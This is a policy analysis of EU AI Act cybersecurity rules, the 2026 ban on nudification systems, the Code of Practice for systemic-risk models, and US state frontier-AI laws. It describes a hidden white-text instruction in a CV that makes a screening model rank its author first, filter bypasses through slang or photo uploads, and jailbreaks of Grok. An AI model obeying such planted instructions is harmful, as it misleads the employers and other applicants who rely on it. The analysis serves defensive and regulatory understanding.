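On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to ensure that the bodies writing these standards work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters for Article 15 in particular because legislators left "appropriate" undefined, and in practice a committee of experts will define it. Outsiders who want to check the committee's work may have to buy the draft, which DIN sells from €149.80.

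### A CV with hidden instructions

Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a CV-screening system will have to meet Article 15. An applicant could add an instruction to rank this candidate first, written in white text on a white background. The recruiter wouldn't see it, but the model would read it along with the rest of the CV.

This is an indirect prompt injection. The applicant's case is easier than that of the recruiter who used the jailbreak, because applicants have permission to submit a CV but not to give instructions to the employer's software, and they normally have no contract with the software's provider.

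Following the draft's steps, the provider would begin with the circumstances. The system accepts files from strangers, and its output affects who gets an interview. Its assets include the rankings, other applicants' records and the employer's private selection criteria. The main vulnerability is that the model receives the CV and the employer's instructions as one run of text. The threat comes from thousands of people who have a motive and need no more skill than it takes to copy a sentence from the internet, so the probability of an attempt is high. The severity depends on what the system can do. If it only ranks CVs, a better-qualified person may lose an interview. If it can also search the applicant database and send e-mails, a hidden instruction could make it leak hundreds of people's personal details.

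The provider could then choose measures such as these:

| Purpose | Possible measure for the CV system |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Convert each file to an image and read only the text a person could see |
| Detect | Compare the visible text with the full text of the file and flag differences |
| Respond | Withhold the automatic score and send the CV to a recruiter |
| Resolve | Repair the file reader and score again every CV that the weakness may have affected |
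| Control | Give the model no access to e-mail or other applicants' records, and let no score reject anyone without human review |

Reading only visible text blocks instructions written in white letters, but an applicant could still put the instruction in small print at the bottom of the page, where a busy recruiter won't notice it. The control measures therefore limit the damage more than any filter does, but human review takes up some of the time the system was supposed to save the employer.

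It is less clear which of the five classes the attack belongs to. The draft describes an adversarial example as an input with a small change from what the system expects, which fits altered images better than a hidden command. Its broader definition of model evasion covers any attack that changes correct behaviour on a particular input. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use, so a CV stored in a searchable database could also count as data poisoning. A provider that took "adversarial example" literally might test thousands of slightly altered CVs and never try a hidden command.

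A realistic test would let testers buy a subscription to the product, as a determined applicant could, and adjust the hidden text until the ranking changes. Testers should also try hidden keywords. An applicant who hides the words "Python" and "project management" in white text exploits the same difference between what the model reads and what the recruiter sees, even though the words aren't instructions. Listing the same invented skills in plain view is only lying, which Article 15 doesn't require software to detect.

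### When general product security counts as AI security

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software such as routers, smart locks and apps. It sets general security requirements for manufacturers, such as safe default settings, access control and security updates, as well as reporting duties after release. Some of these products will also be high-risk AI systems.

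The European Union's 2026 amendment adds Article 42(3) to the AI Act. Under this article, a high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and according to the recitals, legislators repeated it to make it more visible.

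Manufacturers have good reason to want it because, without it, the maker of an AI-controlled product might have to prove the same access controls in two sets of documents.

A company could meet general security requirements and then wrongly claim to have dealt with attacks on AI. A CV-screening program can encrypt its files, require strong passwords and install every update on time, yet still follow instructions hidden in white text on a CV. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, cannot be patched in the usual sense because it exploits how the model processes language, not a mistake in the code.

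The two laws contain some protection against this. The presumption applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for compliance, covers the requirements of Article 15. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter an AI system's behaviour, including through weaknesses specific to AI. Properly applied, the rule therefore reduces paperwork without weakening the requirements. But manufacturers write the declaration themselves, and one that has only assessed ordinary software may not know what to look for.

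When the AI Act was still a draft, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, argued that general standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security, can reduce some of the risks to AI if companies receive guidance on applying them to it. In the CV system, for example, applying the very old security principle of access control to the model, so that it can't open other applicants' records, would limit the damage from a hidden instruction. But no general requirement would specify checking the CV for invisible text.

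Guidance of this kind may not arrive soon, because the Cyber Resilience Act's standards are also at an early stage. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) began the approval process for 17 of them in August 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The first European standard supporting the law appeared on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*).

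Article 42(3) covers only the cybersecurity requirements, so the provider must still show separately that the system is accurate and withstands errors and faults. Because the Act separates accidents from attacks, the provider may have to include the same test, such as how an exam grader responds to smudged paper, in two files. A screening service that employers use only through a website may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and would then have to meet Article 15 directly.

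### British, American and medical-device rules

Outside the AI Act, governments and standards bodies have mostly issued either detailed but voluntary advice on AI or binding security rules for technology in general.

| Rule or guidance | Who must follow it | How far it deals with attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Names four kinds of attack, plus "model flaws" |
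| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody by law, though customers can demand it in contracts | Written for AI |
| NIST's catalogue of attacks | Nobody | Describes attacks and defences in detail |
| NIST's general security controls | US federal agencies | General, with versions for AI proposed in 2025 |
| US law on connected medical devices | Manufacturers seeking approval to sell them | General |

The UK government's voluntary code of January 2025 became the basis for ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard published late that year. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) describes it as covering any AI system in actual use, from design to retirement. It is therefore much wider than Article 15, and would apply to a programming agent as well as a hiring tool. The standard's first principle is that organisations should raise people's awareness of AI security threats.

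The ETSI standard separates "shall" requirements from "should" recommendations. Developers must test a system's security before release, and the organisations that operate it must test it again before putting it into use. The tests must include manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. A major update counts as a new release for security purposes, so it needs a fresh test. This is clearer than China's wording on "important" updates, though there is still room for dispute over which updates are major. ETSI also encourages using independent testers.

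The "shall" requirements in ETSI's standard bind only organisations that claim to follow it or have promised to do so. Woolslayer expects the standard to influence regulators, auditors and buyers anyway. This is plausible because a hospital or bank can cite a standard in a contract far more easily than it can write its own security requirements. However, Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells the kind of testing the standard recommends and would probably benefit from its adoption. Following the standard doesn't give a provider the AI Act's presumption of conformity.

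In the United States, NIST's catalogue of attacks defines common terms for engineers and describes the limits of known defences, but it doesn't specify which measures are enough for a company. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, is closer to a set of requirements. Federal agencies have to use it, and many private companies do so voluntarily. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" that would adapt these controls to AI, with separate versions for generative systems, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. An overlay specifies which existing controls to apply and how. For an agent, that might mean limiting the files it can open, as with an employee's account. This would make AI security part of work agencies already do, but controls designed for accounts and servers are poorly suited to stopping attacks written in ordinary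 English.

The main American example of a binding rule covers medical devices. Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A manufacturer that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell one must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after release and a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this information.

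The statute doesn't mention AI, though its broad wording can cover an attack on a model that reads X-rays. A manufacturer could still list every software component and promise prompt updates without ever testing whether a slightly altered image makes the model miss a tumour. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that lists data poisoning, model evasion and model theft among the threats to consider. Guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, but the officials who review their applications can ask about anything in it.

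A company that sells the same X-ray system in Europe has until August 2028 to meet Article 15, though the EU's medical-device law already contains general IT security requirements. The company can't rely on Article 42(3), because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices covered by their own EU law. If the Commission decides that the medical-device law gives equal protection, parts of Article 15 may never apply to the system.

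## Requiring safeguards against misuse before a system may be sold

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has barred providers from marketing an AI system that readily produces child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards. The rule addresses misuse of systems that are working normally, such as when someone uses an image generator to turn a neighbour's holiday photo into a nude. Article 15, which protects AI systems from attackers, doesn't cover such misuse.

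### The events behind the ban

"Nudification" software turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude by estimating the shape of the body under the clothes. Using it requires no skill. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes services that give away the first few pictures to anyone with an e-mail address. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas) cites a UNICEF study of 11 countries, which found that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in 2025.

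By early January 2026, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children. The European Commission opened a formal investigation. X blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing in some countries and limited the feature to paying subscribers, but Heinz and Batista Cabanas report that users still found prompts that bypassed the restrictions. Biometric Update reports that 61 privacy authorities issued a joint statement expressing particular concern about image generators built into social media.

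EU law had mostly dealt with such images after they were made. Platforms had to remove illegal images once they knew about them, and the AI Act required labels on artificial content, which do little to help a woman whose colleagues have already seen the image.

The problem also affected legislators personally. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including 46 women. That count includes old search results and pages that only advertise a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait. The researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women.

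The European Parliament and the member states added the ban to a bill meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. Parliament approved the bill by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release.

### What the Act prohibits

The amendment adds two practices to the prohibitions in Article 5. Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent. The person must have consented to the making of that particular material, so someone who once posed nude has not thereby agreed to new AI pictures.

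Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, which consent cannot make lawful. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that this material can be entirely synthetic, without originating from a photograph of any child. National law may allow a defence for conduct that is not "without right". *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gives medical and scientific purposes as examples, and the defence can also cover red-teaming.

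Read alone, the two points would outlaw almost every capable image generator. Paragraph 1a narrows them. A provider breaks the rule if

P or (F and not S)

where P means that making such material is the system's intended purpose. F means that the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions, without significant technical modification. S means that the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards, both to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported. A provider with a good filter but no way of dealing with complaints therefore fails S.

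The ban requires both F and missing safeguards. Radel-Cormann describes missing safeguards as if they were a separate ground for the ban, but on that reading a translation program would need a nudity filter. The word "reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can repeat. Developers may still build models that can make such images, because the ban applies only when a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service.

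A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material, and this holds even if the system is lawful and the deployer had to defeat its safeguards first. An advertising agency that makes ordinary pictures with a badly protected generator commits no offence under Article 5, and neither does one that gets a forbidden picture by accident. The Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photo at home is a matter for criminal law, which recital 15 leaves in force.

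### How the safeguards work and fail

Recital 12 lists measures a provider could use but doesn't explain them. The earliest is data cleaning, in which the developer removes sexual images from the training data so that the model has less to learn from and users can't prompt it to produce what it never learned. But nobody can check billions of pictures by hand, and sorting programs miss some. A model can also combine things it learned separately, so removing every illegal picture doesn't guarantee that it can't produce one. Removing all nudity makes this less likely, but it also makes the model worse at anatomical drawings and imitations of classical paintings.

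Refusal training uses examples to teach a model which requests to decline. In many image services, the developer gives this training to a language model that reads each request before an image is generated. The model may fail to refuse a request that doesn't resemble the examples, and many jailbreaks exploit this.

Providers can also control what goes into the model. With safe prompt design, the provider adds instructions to every request, for instance that people in the picture must be clothed. A prompt filter is a separate program that checks the request and blocks it if it looks harmful. Both depend heavily on wording, so users can get around them by using slang or another language, or by uploading a photo with a request that sounds innocent.

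An output filter checks the finished picture, regardless of how the prompt was worded. It can detect nudity fairly well but can't tell whether the person shown consented, because a picture of a willing model and one of an unwilling colleague may look alike. A general-purpose service can avoid this problem by blocking all realistic nudity, but that also blocks lawful adult uses.

Filters work better in combination, though by how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a prompt filter misses 5 percent of harmful requests and an output filter misses 5 percent of harmful pictures. If their errors are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

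0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or one in 400. If the requests that fool one filter always fool the other, it stays at one in 20. A provider that multiplies the two error rates without testing the filters together may greatly overstate its protection.

Usage restrictions range from a sentence in the terms of service to the removal of a feature. X's decision to limit image generation to subscribers makes users easier to identify, but a subscriber can misuse the feature as easily as anyone else. Disabling uploads of photos of people would prevent far more abuse, but it would also block harmless edits, such as brightening a wedding picture. Abuse detection involves looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, such as one account rewording a blocked request twenty times.

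Under notice and action, people can report misuse and the provider must respond. Reports can reveal failures that every other measure missed, but only if someone knows that a harmful image exists. A victim may never learn of an image that circulates in a private chat group. Shultz and colleagues criticise the older EU rules for depending on victims in this way.

Many of these measures stop working once the model leaves the provider's servers:

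| Safeguard | Where it operates | What happens after someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Training data | The gap remains until someone retrains the model with the missing material |
| Refusal training | Model weights | It remains until further training removes it |
| Prompt and output filters | Separate programs around the model | The user can leave them out |
| Usage restrictions | Terms of service and product settings | Licence terms still apply, but settings can be changed |
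| Abuse detection | Provider's servers | The provider no longer sees the requests |
| Notice and action | Provider's complaints service | The provider can publish a corrected version, but old copies still work |

### What "reasonable and adequate" requires

Whether a measure is "reasonable" depends on the specific system, so a free hobby project and a service with millions of users need not take the same measures. Under recital 12, whether a measure is "adequate" depends on demonstrable results, judged against the state of the art and foreseeable attempts at circumvention.

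Because the standard refers to the state of the art, legislators don't have to amend the law whenever filters improve. But a product can also become unlawful although its provider has changed nothing, since a filter that was among the best in 2026 may be poor by 2028. Small providers will find the standard hard to follow without guidance.

Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital also accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. At Grok's rate of 6,700 images an hour, a filter that stopped 99 percent would still let through 67 an hour, or about 1,600 a day. That is a large reduction, but few people would call it reliable prevention. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it, so relying on the recital's weaker standard is risky for a provider. But no known filter stops everything, and a strict reading of "reliably" would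 ban every general image generator. A court will probably look for a standard between the two, and a provider will be in a better position if it can show how many forbidden images get through as well as what percentage it blocks.

The calculation treats all 6,700 images as forbidden, but the ban on non-consensual material wouldn't cover all of them. It doesn't apply to partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Point (ba) therefore doesn't protect an adult when a stranger uses Grok to depict them in a bikini, however humiliating the picture.

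The duty to correct misuse continues after release. When people get around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and how it was distributed. Providers that keep control of a system, for example by running it through a website, could follow up on misuse and report it, within the limits of privacy law. Neither the article nor the recital sets a deadline. Shultz and colleagues point out that newly enacted American and British rules require removal of such images within 48 hours, but removing an image is much quicker than repairing the generator that made it.

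### An undressing app

If an app is advertised as able to undress anyone, its intended purpose is to make forbidden images, and no filter can make it legal to sell. If the seller instead says that the app is only for pictures of consenting adults, it still needs, under the recital, appropriate means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person in the picture. This applies to any system intended for intimate images.

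Researchers uploaded a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a woman to the ten most popular nudification sites. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, eight sites removed clothing and six undressed the woman completely without payment. The only safeguard the researchers found was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent. A ticked box doesn't show that the person in the picture consented, so these sites would almost certainly fail the test.

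The woman didn't exist, so the researchers harmed nobody, but they also didn't produce an image of an identifiable person. A site could argue that it would have stopped a picture of a real woman, but it would have trouble convincing a court with only a tick-box as evidence.

### A general image generator that users have tricked

A large company sells an image generator with prompt and output filters, and users discover a phrase that gets past both and produces nudes. Nudes are then a reproducible outcome of the product, even though they aren't its purpose, so the company's position depends on its safeguards. These are probably inadequate if competitors' filters already stop the phrase, or if it has circulated on forums for three months while the company did nothing. A company that had tested its filters against skilled attackers and blocked the phrase within a day would have a good defence.

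The human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch wanted a similar distinction. Its brief on the proposals, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), argues that nobody can rule out circumvention completely, and that the law shouldn't ban systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. The final text differs in that it refers to circumvention without "significant technical modification". This could matter because a user who spends a hundred hours rewording prompts hasn't modified the system. The provider would have to argue that such persistence wasn't reasonably foreseeable, which is harder now that researchers have published so many adaptive attacks.

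### An open-weight model that someone has retrained

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Suppose a developer removes sexual material from an image model's training data and then publishes the model. Someone else retrains it on pornography and offers the result on a website. That person has placed a new system on the market and is responsible for it as its provider. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argue that liability should fall on whoever removed the safeguards, and that rules that also held the original developer responsible could endanger open-source AI.

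The original developer's position is less certain. If retraining counts as significant technical modification, the ban does not make the developer responsible for the outcome, but courts may find that harder to accept as retraining gets cheaper. A developer who publishes only weights, without an interface, could also argue that it has supplied a model and not an AI system, which is what Article 5 covers.

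Recital 12 helps open-source developers by tying corrective measures to how a system was released. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so the developer might publish a better-protected version and ask hosting sites to remove the retrained one. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models and gateway sites that direct visitors to nudification tools. Their concern is justified because someone who retrains a model anonymously from abroad may be impossible to punish. Still, making the original developer liable for every altered copy would effectively ban publishing capable image models, and legislators who want that should say so. A narrower duty to clean the training data before release would require the one safeguard that is fairly hard to undo.

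### The free-expression objection

A law that prevents a picture from being made interferes with expression more than one that punishes its publication, and it can affect artists and satirists as well as abusers. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported a ban but wanted the consent requirement to include an exception for artistic freedom and satire. Article 5 contains no such exception.

The European Union replies in recital 14 that the ban justifiably interferes with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, because it protects the rights of others and is "closely tailored". The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and only where the system increases nudity or sexual explicitness. Providers of general tools need only reasonable and adequate safeguards.

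The reply is mostly convincing for satire. A cartoonist can still draw a minister naked. A lifelike nude of the minister riding a dragon is forbidden, because realism under recital 12 depends on the person's face, voice or body and not on the scene, but satirists can make nearly any political point without such an image.

Filters that block lawful pictures by mistake are a bigger problem. A provider risks a heavy fine for blocking too little but no penalty under Article 5 for blocking too much, so it has a reason to reject breast-cancer diagrams and photographs of statues along with abusive images. China's standard for generative AI suggests a limit on how many harmless questions a model may refuse, and the EU could put a similar limit in its guidance.

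### The first days of enforcement

That guidance is still a draft. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced it on 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore have to comply before the Commission settles how it will interpret "adequate".

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office is responsible when the same corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or when the system is part of a very large platform. It would therefore handle a chatbot like Grok on X. A national authority would normally handle a small undressing app built on someone else's model.

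*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the first day of the ban. The ten sites had over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only site that appeared to have gone was governed by Estonian law. Green members of the European Parliament, who had pushed for quick enforcement, commissioned the research. A check on the first day can't show how well the ban will work in a year, but it suggests that most of these sites didn't expect to be caught.

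Many sites operate from outside the EU, where its authorities have little power over them. The Commission has therefore also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to question companies that lead users to them. It asked Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta what they do to stop the spread of nudification apps. An offshore site can ignore a letter from the Commission more easily than the loss of its card payments, and Shultz and colleagues would add legal duties for payment providers, as well as for web hosts and the registrars that sell domain names.

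Britain has new criminal offences covering tools that generate intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences. Criminal law works well against someone who knowingly builds an undressing app, but the EU's test of safeguards is more useful against a company whose general image generator has a weak filter.

### Extending the model to cyber and biological misuse

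Some of Article 5's structure would easily apply to other kinds of misuse. A ban on selling systems intended for crime would cover phishing tools like WormGPT and FraudGPT. A duty to correct observed misuse makes just as much sense for a programming agent that helps attackers break into a company's network.

The test of foreseeable outcomes is harder to transfer because it requires a clear description of the forbidden output. Child sexual abuse material is illegal in nearly every context, so a filter can block it without knowing who requested it. Intimate images are harder to screen because a filter can't detect whether the person shown consented, but a general image service can refuse to generate any and lose little of its value.

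A cybersecurity service can't refuse everyone, because that would turn away defenders. A hospital's security team and a thief can use the same program to search the hospital's network for weak points, and only the hospital's permission distinguishes the two uses, as consent does for images. A tick-box or the user's word isn't enough to show permission, since spies have posed as security testers to Claude. A workable law would have to require reliable evidence of permission for the most dangerous functions, such as running an attack against a named network, but not for general programming help.

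Biological misuse poses a further difficulty because a single answer about growing a virus is usually a small step towards a weapon, and vaccine researchers need many of the same answers. Judging which answers matter also takes expertise that FAR.AI's automated grader often lacked. Legislators could name a short list of outputs, such as detailed instructions for making a listed pathogen more transmissible, and require state-of-the-art safeguards against those. But they would have to set the standard at "sufficiently reduce" rather than "reliably prevent", because expert red-teamers can still break well-protected models.

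## Duties on developers of the most capable models

A ban on particular outputs works only if legislators can describe them, which is hard for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Article 55 of the EU AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to look for the dangers themselves, reduce them and document what they did. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with a similar aim, but those laws depend much more on the plan each developer writes for itself.

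### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives providers four duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that providers should do this testing especially before they first release a model, and may use their own staff or independent outsiders.

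Few companies have these duties. The experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter assumed it would be 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains.

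Article 55 doesn't specify how hard testers must try or how much risk a provider may accept. The Code gives detailed guidance on testing but leaves the acceptable level of risk largely to the provider.

A provider that follows the Code writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risks. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, estimates their probability and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before releasing the model.

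To make this decision, the provider divides each main risk into tiers based on what a model can do. One cyber tier might begin where a model can break into a well-defended network without expert help. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the current model's abilities. The provider must also leave a safety margin in case people get around its safeguards. But the provider chooses the tiers, and the Code sets no maximum probability of a disaster.

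Every provider has to examine the four specified risks, which the Code defines mostly by scale. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them possible for less skilled people. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also covers help that significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors. Harmful manipulation concerns large populations or powerful decision-makers, so fraud against one person wouldn't count. Loss of control can happen without any malicious user. Child sexual abuse material appears only in a longer list of examples that providers consult when looking for further risks.

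### Safeguards that have to withstand attack

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards to be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". It also requires providers to consider how they release the model. A provider that publishes weights can't rely on refusal training, so it must either use a safeguard that is harder to undo or show that the risks are acceptable without one.

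The Code doesn't define "sufficiently". Since the safeguards are meant to keep risks acceptable, what counts as sufficient depends on the tiers the provider has chosen. The Code is more demanding about evidence, requiring providers to test their safeguards under attack, and to test them harder the more the release decision depends on them. A light test of the filters may be enough for a model that can't help with a biological weapon even when it never refuses, but the filters need thorough adversarial testing if they are all that prevents the model from helping.

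Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They need adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including time to design the tests and analyse the results.

Expert red-teamers can still break well-protected models, so a provider has to argue that the remaining attacks are difficult enough, or that it would detect them soon enough, to keep the risk acceptable. The Code therefore relies more on the provider documenting this argument than on the model reaching a fixed test score.

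### Outside evaluators

Article 55 lets a provider do all its own testing, but the Code requires independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A provider doesn't need them if it has searched early enough and found nobody qualified, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model. It also doesn't need them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

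To use that second exception, the provider must show that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also know of no difference in safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The earlier model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, even if nobody assessed it under the Code. This potentially serious loophole matters less as new models become more capable than those of 2025.

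After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, for example on users' confidential data, the provider must not sue them or retaliate by technical means, such as suspending their accounts. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Researchers requested a similar safe harbour in 2024, but this one protects only evaluators the provider has accepted.

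### Protecting weights against theft

The Code requires every provider to plan for attempts to steal a model's weights by outsiders who don't work for a state. It describes these attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company.

Providers must also plan for insiders and any other attackers they expect. The Code doesn't name state hackers here, but a state-sponsored group used Claude Code for espionage in 2025, so a leading developer could hardly claim not to expect states to take an interest in its models.

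The Code then lists specific measures. A provider must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and set up alerts for attempts to copy them to an unmanaged device. It must check at least every six months which people and programs still need access. It must run background checks on staff who could access the weights, and isolate models so they can't copy themselves out. Limits on how much data a model can output slow down a thief who already has access. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to the AI Office.

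These requirements are much more precise than the wording on jailbreaks, probably because companies have protected secret files for decades but chatbots for only a few years. The requirements don't guarantee success, and under the Code, providers need outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate.

A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief could get a better one for free. But the Code doesn't specify how to compare two models with different strengths. A model might be worse than the best open-weight model at most tasks but better at designing viruses, and an overall comparison would exempt it even though it was worth stealing. The duty also ends when a provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

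### Who has signed the Code

In September 2026, the Commission's list on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) contained 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list.

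Providers that haven't signed still have to comply with Article 55. They have more freedom in how they manage risk, but must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. The Commission is therefore likely to use it for comparison even when assessing companies that haven't signed.

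A company's signature doesn't show that its safeguards work. Although xAI had agreed to make its safeguards "sufficiently robust", FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, even by random search. Establishing whether xAI broke that commitment would require a closer examination of what Grok can do and the tiers xAI set.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

American states began with stricter proposals. California's governor vetoed the bill SB 1047 in 2024, and after the controversy over it, state legislators shifted from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. Legislators dropped the annual independent audits and the duty to disclose testing that were in a stricter predecessor, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s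 SB 53*. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53 covers "frontier" developers, who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes any role outside evaluators played.

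New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially differed considerably from California's law. The state amended it in March 2026 to align the two, as IAPP's *The new frontier* describes. In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which uses "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

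| Rule | Who is covered | What developers publish | Required strength of safeguards | Protection of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 55 and the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | "Sufficiently robust" under attack, judged against tiers the developer sets | Listed measures or equivalents, planned against a described attacker |
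| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Framework, plus a report on each new model | None, but developers must follow their own framework | Framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights |
| New York: RAISE Act | Nearly the same developers, if they develop or operate the model at least partly in New York | Largely as in California | None, as in California | Follows California's approach |
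| Illinois: SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Framework and related disclosures, largely as in California | None, but outside auditors check compliance | Follows California's approach |

The Code and SB 53 differ most clearly on how developers must protect model weights. The Code requires encryption, a register of copies and background checks, or measures that achieve the same objectives. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its security practices, so a developer with poor security could comply by describing its practices accurately and following them.

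Only California's law is fully in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Most of the Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that its framework and audit duties start later. The audits begin in 2028.

The main addition in Illinois is that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds this duty in neither of the other two laws. An auditor could discover that a company skipped tests it had promised to run. But if the company promised only easy tests, an audit limited to compliance could produce a favourable report even if the model is easy to jailbreak.

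Illinois law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California imposes a similar duty. These duties matter because thieves and disloyal employees can target a model long before customers get access to it.

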